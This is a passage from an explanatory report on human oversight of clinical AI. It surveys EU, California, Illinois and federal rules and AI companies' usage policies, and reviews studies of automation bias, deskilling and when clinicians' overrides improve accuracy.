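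The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it belongs to one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. It must consider each year whether to change the list. In the first of these reviews, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), many member states said they saw no need to change the list yet, largely because the high-risk rules hadn't started to apply.

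A use on the high-risk list stays there even if a human makes the final decision. In its draft, the European Commission reasons that the act requires human involvement in high-risk systems, so that involvement can't also be a reason to exempt them. Human review does matter, however, when software performs a minor task. Software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits can be exempt from the high-risk rules because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, even though the summaries are presumably meant to save them that reading.

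### California's duty to preserve judgment

California recently adopted the fourth demand, which sounds the weakest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). The final text places two prohibitions and one duty on hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026).

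The section prohibits using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, if only a nurse may give a certain injection, a clinic can't use an app to guide a receptionist through giving it. Trainees may use AI within a supervised course, and the section doesn't cover paperwork and messages that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders.

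The duty applies whenever an AI system's output informs a patient's care. The practice must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", but the law does not require the provider to exercise it. Some summaries miss this distinction. *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, says practices must take steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, and describes the bill under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call".

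Earlier drafts were closer to that description. The bill, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, was first meant to stop AI from replacing professional judgment. After heavy opposition, legislators substituted two more specific duties. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the April version, which would have required a practice to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on a clinical AI system's output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output. "Clinical decision" included educating families and handing a patient over to another professional. Each violation could have cost up to $2,500.

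The California Hospital Association (CHA) asked legislators to vote against this version. Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, argued for the association that AI helps clinicians detect cancer early and notice patients who are getting worse, and that the bill needed amending. By July the bill no longer contained the "based solely" clause or the duty to ensure that someone exercised judgment. The enacted law also omits the civil penalty, which leaves enforcement mainly to the licensing boards. CHA's *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as neutral.

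The removed clause would have made a difference when a doctor can read every file and change every dose but approves whatever the software suggests without looking. Under April's version, the clinic would have broken the law, because the decisions rested on the software alone and nobody had exercised judgment. Under the enacted duty, the clinic can answer that the doctor was able to check and change the decisions. There is a case for the weaker wording, because a clinic can hardly guarantee that a doctor exercises judgment, even though it can control the doctor's schedule and screen.

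Other rules still apply to that doctor. In its account of the July text, the Medical Board of California notes that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, and that doctors must meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a reasonably prudent colleague. A lawyer could also argue that software performs a clinical function "independently" if its suggestions are always accepted unread. The law doesn't define that word, so a board or a court will have to decide how much a person must do before the AI is no longer acting alone.

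Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, that would have protected workers from retaliation for relying on a clinical AI system's output or for declining to. According to Holland & Knight, he said that the bill's standard of proof was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge such disputes. California law will therefore preserve clinicians' ability to disagree with the software, but will not give them this added protection from retaliation.

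### Illinois and the federal agencies

Illinois went much further for therapy. House Bill 1806, which became law in August 2025, forbids AI to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. A licensed therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan, but must review and approve it. This is a strict form of the first demand, since it applies to each plan and specifies who must approve it. The law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and each violation of the law can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

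California considered similar limits in SB 903, which would also have required licensed professionals to approve diagnoses and treatment plans written by AI. Newsom vetoed it, saying its broad definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools. Several other states restrict insurers' use of AI to deny care, while Utah has begun a pilot in which AI renews some prescriptions.

A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 sets the main rules for the federal government's own use of AI. A system counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, train the staff who run them, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements in particular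 cases. The memorandum applies to veterans' hospitals, which are federal, but not to private clinics or county child-protection agencies.

### What AI companies ask of their customers

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models also set conditions in their contracts with customers. A company can cut off a customer who ignores these conditions, but a patient usually can't enforce them.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a usage policy that took effect in September 2025. Its list of high-risk uses includes healthcare and insurance but doesn't name child protection. For the listed uses, a qualified professional in the field must review the AI's advice or decision before it reaches the person concerned or becomes final, and the business must disclose that it used AI. Healthcare includes diagnosis, patient care and therapy, but not general wellness advice such as tips on sleep.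 The review and disclosure requirements apply when the output goes to consumers, not when it goes from one business to another.

OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits users from providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It also prohibits them from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Those areas include medicine, insurance and essential government services. A child-protection hotline could plausibly count as an essential government service. The second rule requires only a human reviewer, who might have no training in the subject.

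After OpenAI published that version, Karan Singhal, who leads its health work, denied reports that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice and said it would keep helping people understand health information. So a clinic that sends patients AI-written treatment advice needs a professional to take part, but a father can ask ChatGPT about his daughter's rash without one. Both companies revise their policies, so a business should check the version its contract refers to.

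### One clinic under all these rules

Imagine a clinic whose software reads 60 patients' records overnight and suggests a change of medicine or dose for each. In the morning a doctor sees a list of names and suggestions with a button marked "approve all". The doctor can open any record and change any suggestion, but usually spends three minutes on the whole list, or three seconds per patient.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it would require here |
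|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The clinic, and possibly the software company after SCHUFA | A doctor who really weighs each suggestion, or else explicit consent (or a suitable law) and the safeguards that go with it |
| UK rules | The clinic | Much the same for health data, with "meaningful human involvement" as the test |
| AI Act, Article 14, probably from August 2028 | The software company | A system that the doctor can understand, override and stop, and that guards against over-reliance |
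| California AB 1979, from January 2027 | The clinic | Reasonable steps to keep the doctor able to judge, and no treatment by AI acting independently |
| Illinois HB 1806, if the suggestions are for therapy | The therapist, and any company offering the service | A licensed therapist's review and approval of each plan |
| Federal memorandum, if the clinic is a federal one | The agency | Testing, training, suitable oversight and, where appropriate, human review and appeal |
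| Anthropic's policy, if patients receive the output | The business using the model | Review by a qualified professional before the advice goes out, and disclosure |
| OpenAI's policy | The business using the model | Involvement of a licensed professional, and human review of medical decisions |

None of these rules forbids approving suggestions in batches or sets a minimum number of minutes per patient. The GDPR and the British rules are the hardest for this clinic to meet, because they depend on how much the doctor really influences each decision. In three seconds, a doctor can read a name and a dose but can't discover that a patient's kidneys are failing. The clinic could instead ask all 60 patients for explicit consent to automated decisions, but it would then be admitting that the software decides, and would have to provide a doctor for any patient who wanted one.

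The AI Act would mostly change the software. Its maker might add a note on the system's known weaknesses, a warning about over-reliance and a way to halt the overnight run. The maker could comply with Article 14 even if the doctor kept pressing "approve all", provided the design made effective oversight possible. The clinic would separately have to put a trained person with real authority in charge of oversight. The maker might also breach the act by including a button that invites approval without reading, since it could then hardly claim to have countered automation bias.

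In Illinois, a therapist who handled plans this way would have approved all 60, and a regulator would have to argue that glancing at a list isn't a review. Both company policies leave the same gap, because they ask for a professional or a human to take part but don't specify what that person must read.

The clinic's software will have recorded when the doctor opened the list and when the approvals went through. A European regulator could treat that record as evidence that no person meaningfully took part in the 60 decisions. A California licensing board applying AB 1979 would also have to find out whether the doctor could have taken longer. If the clinic books the first patient five minutes after the list arrives, the doctor doesn't have time to use their authority over the suggestions.

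## Do clinicians catch an AI's errors?

More time would help the doctor at that clinic only if doctors can tell an AI's good suggestions from its bad ones when they review them carefully. Researchers test this by planting errors in the advice and recording what clinicians decide. In these experiments, clinicians rejected some of the wrong advice but accepted much of it, even when they had training in AI and several minutes for each case.

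### Wrong advice from a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The course covered how to judge a model's output critically, which should have prepared the doctors to catch errors. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o along with the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors had access to the unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

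Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They graded the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the tests the doctor would order next. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given sound advice also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

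These averages probably understate how much wrong advice lowers the score of a doctor who reads it. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so if the whole loss came from the other three, the doctors given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on those. Also, only about 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

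But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap is harm from the wrong advice. If the doctors with partly wrong advice would have scored 73% on their own, the errors did them no harm overall, and they only missed out on the help that the other group received. If they would have scored 85%, the errors caused the whole gap. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know which is closer to the truth.

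### A stethoscope that gradually fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) measured how people performed unaided. Their experiment used recorded heart sounds and an AI that labelled each one "normal" or "abnormal". The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors. Before starting, they read that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation.

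Each participant judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten and could replay them freely. The researchers had set the AI's labels by hand so that the number of correct ones fell steadily, from nine in the first block to none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's label before they listened. The other half listened and answered before seeing the label, and could then change their answer. Their first answers provide an unaided baseline, which stayed about level through all four blocks, so the later recordings weren't harder.

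| Block | AI alone | Participants with the AI | Against the unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | No shortfall reported |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Worse |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Worse |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | Worse |

In the last block, every label was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they overrode the AI. They did this 58% of the time and accepted the false label the other 42%. Half of the recordings were normal, and random guessing would have scored about 50%.

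Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. The share rose to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.4 out of 5 in the first block and still at 3.0 in the last, when it was always wrong.

Like Allegheny County's call workers, the participants were better at rejecting single wrong outputs than at noticing that the system had a fault. A person can reject a label because one heart sounds odd, but noticing a fault requires remembering how often the labels have seemed odd lately, which people seem to do badly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction because they can monitor results across many patients.

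### Two tests of successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging whether human oversight works requires first defining success. They propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone.

The first test is whether a person using the AI is more accurate than the AI alone. Participants failed it in the first block, when they scored 81% with help from an AI that scored 90%, but passed it in the other three. The second test is whether a person using the AI is more accurate than a person working without it. Participants passed this test in the first block and failed it in the other three.

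Because the two tests are joined by "or", passing either one counts as success. By that standard, the participants succeeded in every block, including the one where they accepted four in ten of the false labels. A hospital should want to pass both tests. The second is more useful when the software may be malfunctioning, because the first only requires doing better than the AI, which is very easy when the AI is always wrong.

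### Missed cancers and false alarms

Radiologists showed a similar weakness some years earlier. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each one to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

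When the AI suggested the correct category for a mammogram, the least experienced radiologists chose correctly 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When the AI was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong.

For a while this was the best-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine, but it has the same gap as the Pakistani trial. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with those of radiologists reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI rather than how they work with a real product.

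AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study from July 2026 that dealt with both problems. A team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge 60 mammograms unaided, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these unaided (about ten cancers), but only 39% with the tool (five or six). Oversight therefore failed badly in these cases by the second of the two tests above.

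The tool's false alarms, by contrast, did not make readers less accurate. Of the 14 healthy cases in the set in which the tool had marked something, readers correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the tool. In one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so with the tool, which had given its own marks scores of 35 or less out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Both results would also follow if readers became less willing to mark anything that the tool had not rated highly.

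Readers did worse with the tool when it had missed a cancer, but better when it had raised a false alarm. A false alarm puts a mark on the screen for the reader to check, while a missed cancer goes unmarked. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes rested on the cancers it had missed slightly less often when they had the tool, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This is consistent with less careful searching, but the change is tiny compared with the loss of almost half of the detections. All the readers worked without the tool first, so the order may have affected the results.

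### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy is to require clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing technique. Clinicians then have to examine the evidence themselves, and they can use the AI's answer to check their view instead of to form it. Schlicker and colleagues expected the participants who judged first to catch more errors.

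Across the whole experiment, participants who judged the heart sounds before seeing the label performed about as well as those who saw the label first. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52% and those who saw the label first scored 65%. The 52% is more troubling because these participants had scored higher just before the label appeared, so some of them must have entered the right answer and then changed it to the wrong one.

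*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two orders, with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% on written cases with conventional resources only, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The three-point difference between the orders wasn't statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who answered first.

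This trial had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about whether doctors catch them. It did unexpectedly show that the AI can anchor on the doctor's answer when the doctor goes first. The system was supposed to analyse each case independently, but doctors who went first pasted in their own answers together with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who reads such a list may think that a second opinion has confirmed her answer when the AI has partly copied it. Hiding her answer from the AI until it has produced its own would presumably prevent this.

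Judging first may still be worthwhile because, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. In Everett's trial, it added about a minute and a half per case, excluding participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

### Why clinicians accept wrong answers

Anchoring is the usual explanation. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it and look for evidence that supports it, so a doctor who has read "normal" listens for signs that the heart is normal. Anchoring must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer weren't protected from its errors.

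The heart-sound experiment suggests a second explanation, that people adopt the AI's confidence and lose some of their own. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell over the four blocks, although those answers were as accurate as before. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so when the label kept contradicting what they heard, they seem to have doubted their own hearing first. Schlicker and colleagues offer this interpretation tentatively, and suspect that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% encouraged the effect.

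Given that figure, deferring to the AI was reasonable. Suppose a doctor knows that she judges about 75% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the AI alone will be right in 24% of all cases, and she alone in 3%. So when they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right eight times out of nine. Her reasoning is sound, but the 96% figure stopped being true when the AI began to fail, and nobody told her. This suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a sensible response to outdated information, in which case urging doctors to be more critical would be a weak remedy.

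Clinicians' confidence can also mislead them when they diagnose children. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes clinicians who diagnosed autism with and without an AI aid. They were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the aid, a difference just short of statistical significance, but their confidence didn't depend on whether the aid was correct. A chatbot's fluent, assured prose might add to this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

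Trusting an AI's wrong recommendations less doesn't always stop clinicians from accepting them. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an experiment with mostly nurses, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones, possibly because they had no easy way to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its answers are harder to verify. It also reports that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

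Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, because people learn from a long run of correct answers that checking is wasted effort. Dratsch's team deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and ten were enough. A hospital's software may give thousands of correct answers before a serious mistake.

These experiments provide less direct evidence about time pressure. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. All three apply to pathologists who count abnormal cells in bone marrow, and hospitals want AI for that job partly because pathologists have too little time. But the doctors in Pakistan accepted wrong answers even with more than 12 minutes per case, and so did the heart-sound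 participants, who could listen as often as they wanted. The doctor with three seconds per patient would presumably do worse, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Planted errors and real ones

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a working clinic, so the results exaggerate the total harm. Half of the advice given to one group in Pakistan was wrong, and so were 12 of the 40 later suggestions in Dratsch's experiment. If an AI is wrong in 4% of cases and doctors accept half of its errors, two patients in every 100 receive a wrong answer because of it, which may be fewer than doctors would misdiagnose without it.

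The high error rate in the laboratory probably made errors easier to catch. Half the labels in the heart-sound study were wrong, which gave participants plenty of warning, yet most never noticed. A doctor who sees one wrong label a month has almost no warning. Doctors could well miss a larger share of errors in practice than participants did in the laboratory, even though there are fewer errors to catch.

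Clinicians in practice can go back to the patient, which a written case doesn't allow. A doctor who doubts a "normal" label can take the patient's blood pressure, ask about breathlessness or listen again with the patient in another position. The heart-sound participants had only a recording and a line or two about the patient, but they weren't tired and had no other patients waiting.

The studies also used GPT-4o and GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models doctors can use at the end of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this affects how often doctors see errors more than how they respond to them, because the researchers in the Pakistani trial wrote the errors themselves. The same method works with any model, and a later trial by Qazi's team used it with ChatGPT-5.1 to test whether warning signals help. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones a newer model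 would make. A newer model's errors may be subtler, and doctors would then catch fewer of them.

Clinicians differ in how much they rely on AI. The nurse experiment contrasts its results with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect. The dermatologists were judging skin images, which fall within their specialty, and that may be why they trusted themselves more. Low reliance also means leaving some good advice unused.

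### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

These experiments were short, but hospitals use their software for years, which may be long enough for the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about. The best-known medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

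In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. In these examinations, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

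A fall of that size in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned that this extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The two groups of patients also differed somewhat, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

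Another result in the study supports that caution. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues infer that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined from using it. But we would also expect low rates both with and without AI if the doctors were rushed, or if fewer of the new patients had adenomas.

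Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it, although some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the final phase.

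Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right. When the Polish doctors' unaided performance fell, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore be a drop in attention that ends once doctors stop using the tool. It would still be a problem for a hospital that relies on its doctors to check the AI, since they would be using it all the time.

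A Japanese study makes that explanation less likely. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so examinations with and without it ran side by side, as in Poland. Detection without AI did not decline, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for one period with AI and one without, in random order. This would separate the effect of the tool from the effects of practice, workload and a different set of patients.

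## Does a clinician still help when the AI is more accurate?

Researchers planted most of the errors in those experiments, but hospitals hope to buy software that makes very few errors. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the doctors who check it, their checking could make the results worse.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 scored 92% on the cases without a doctor, which was 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had no AI, as estimated by the statistical model (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

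The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that could have raised their scores a good deal. They did use it, as far as the surviving transcripts show. But 16 of the 25 doctors with access had used such chatbots less than once a month or never, while the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did clearly better with a customised GPT-4 than without it. Some of the gap in 2023 therefore probably came from doctors' inexperience with chatbots.

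### Newer models and real emergencies

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on the same six cases. It scored 97%, which wasn't significantly better than GPT-4's 92%. The gap was much larger on five cases about what to do next for a patient, where o1-preview scored 89%, GPT-4 alone 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, and doctors with ordinary resources 34%.

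The study also used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's visit, the full o1 model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses from the information then on file. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told their source, and could rarely tell whether a list came from a doctor or the model.

| Point in the visit | o1 had the exact or a very close diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor |
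|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the staff knew least about the patient. By the time of admission, it was less than three points ahead of the better doctor. Two doctors are a small sample, and nobody treated a patient on the model's advice. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that referred to emergency room decisions, because the task was to give a second opinion, not to manage patients (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*). Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs immediate treatment and where to send patients, and that these decisions don't always depend on the exact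 diagnosis.

The model's advantage was also less certain for the most dangerous conditions. In a set of teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than the doctors did. The model gave only 18 responses, so the comparison could have been too small to detect a real difference.

Today's models are several generations newer than o1 and presumably even better at cases like these. Good software can probably now name a diagnosis from written information more accurately than a typical doctor. However, "AI alone" is a slightly misleading label for these results, because people had gathered the information. The Boston records contained what nurses and doctors had asked, measured and noticed. The model read only text, so it could take a patient's struggle to breathe into account only if somebody had written it down.

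High scores on written cases may not carry over to images either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which five leading general-purpose models from 2025 interpreted one head scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blockage for a bleed and put it on the wrong side of the brain. A single scan can't show how often this happens, but treating the patient for a bleed could have caused serious harm.

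### When does an override help?

Suppose that the information is complete and the decision is yes or no, such as whether a heart valve is diseased. Three numbers then determine whether a reviewer improves accuracy:

- *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right.
- *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *w* is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

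Suppose the AI is correct in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct answers and corrects a share *c* of its errors. The share of correct decisions after review is then a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c. This is higher than *a* only if (1 − a)c is greater than aw, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors. If the reviewer also overturns 5% of the AI's correct answers, accuracy rises to 90.5%. If the reviewer overturns 10% of them, accuracy falls to 86%. Because the AI gives nine correct answers for every error, the reviewer has to correct another nine percent of the errors to offset each additional one percent of correct answers overturned.

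An AI that is 98% accurate gives 49 correct answers for every error, so a reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of errors they catch (*c*) is more than 49 times the share of correct answers they wrongly overturn (*w*). A reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% of the correct answers must catch more than 49% of the errors. One who overturns 2% must catch more than 98%, and one who overturns 3% would lower accuracy even if they caught every error.

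A reviewer whose judgment stays the same can therefore go from helping to harming accuracy as the AI improves. The first reviewer above, with *c* at 50% and *w* at 5%, breaks even when the AI is right about 91% of the time. If an update raises the AI's accuracy from 90% to 95%, review by the same person, with the same *c* and *w*, lowers it to about 93%. In practice *c* and *w* would probably change too, since the remaining errors might be harder to spot and the reviewer might learn to override less often. A reviewer who never overrides the AI has a *c* and a *w* of zero, so nominal review doesn't change accuracy.

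### What reviewers do in practice

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final one. Most sets used a simulated AI. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate *c* and *w* for each set.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | AI errors corrected (*c*) | Correct answers overturned (*w*) | Clinicians with AI |
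|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 76% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 59% | 29% | 17% | 66% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 83% | 73% | 49% | 16% | 78% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 81% | 78% | 39% | 10% | 80% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 63% | 10% | 84% |
| Spinal fractures | 78% | 79% | 86% | 11% | 88% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 73% | 77% | 42% | 5% | 80% |

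In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the two together did worse than the AI alone. In the last three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the two together beat both.

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, but they also overturned a fifth of its correct answers, so they added more errors than they fixed. The doctors examining growths in the large bowel corrected a much smaller share of errors but still improved the result, because they seldom overruled the AI when it was right.

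Under-reliance on the AI may explain the pattern in the first four tasks better than the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In their counts, clinicians who started with the right answer gave it up for the AI's wrong one only 9% to 15% of the time. When clinicians started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they kept their own answer in most cases, and did so 84% of the time for the knee scans. This is the opposite of the automation bias in the experiments with planted errors. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first may have made them more stubborn, so the result might not hold where they see the AI's answer straight away.

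The researchers also prove when a clinician working with a more accurate AI will outperform both the clinician and the AI alone. If clinicians never change an answer on which they and the AI agree, this happens if, and only if, they are right more often than wrong when they keep their own answer despite the AI's disagreement. The knee radiologists were right to do so 202 times and wrong 238 times. A hospital could keep this tally for any software whose results it can later verify, if it records the doctor's answer before the doctor sees the AI's.

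### When one kind of error costs more

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which suits few medical decisions. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a disease. It misses 40 of the ill patients and raises 60 false alarms, making 100 errors in total. Two reviewers then each correct 50 of those errors. The first looks mainly for missed disease and adds many new false alarms, while the second mostly dismisses alarms. The last column counts one missed case as equal to ten false alarms.

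| | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 60 | 90% | 460 |
| With the cautious reviewer | 15 | 125 | 86% | 275 |
| With the reviewer who dismisses alarms | 55 | 40 | 90.5% | 590 |

The cautious reviewer makes the results less accurate but much less harmful, while the other reviewer does the opposite. The cautious reviewer prevents 25 missed cases and adds 65 false alarms, so this review is worthwhile if a missed case is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true for a cancer that surgeons could still remove, but it may not be if the disease grows slowly and a false alarm leads to risky surgery.

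This still doesn't prove that the hospital needs a person. The hospital could instead set the software to raise an alarm on weaker evidence, which would also find more disease and produce more false alarms. If the adjusted software missed only 15 patients and raised 100 false alarms, it would do better than the cautious reviewer. A fair test compares the reviewer with the software at its best setting, not only at the setting the manufacturer chose.

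### What the reviews of many studies found

The pattern in those seven tasks also appears in much larger collections of evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, many of them outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

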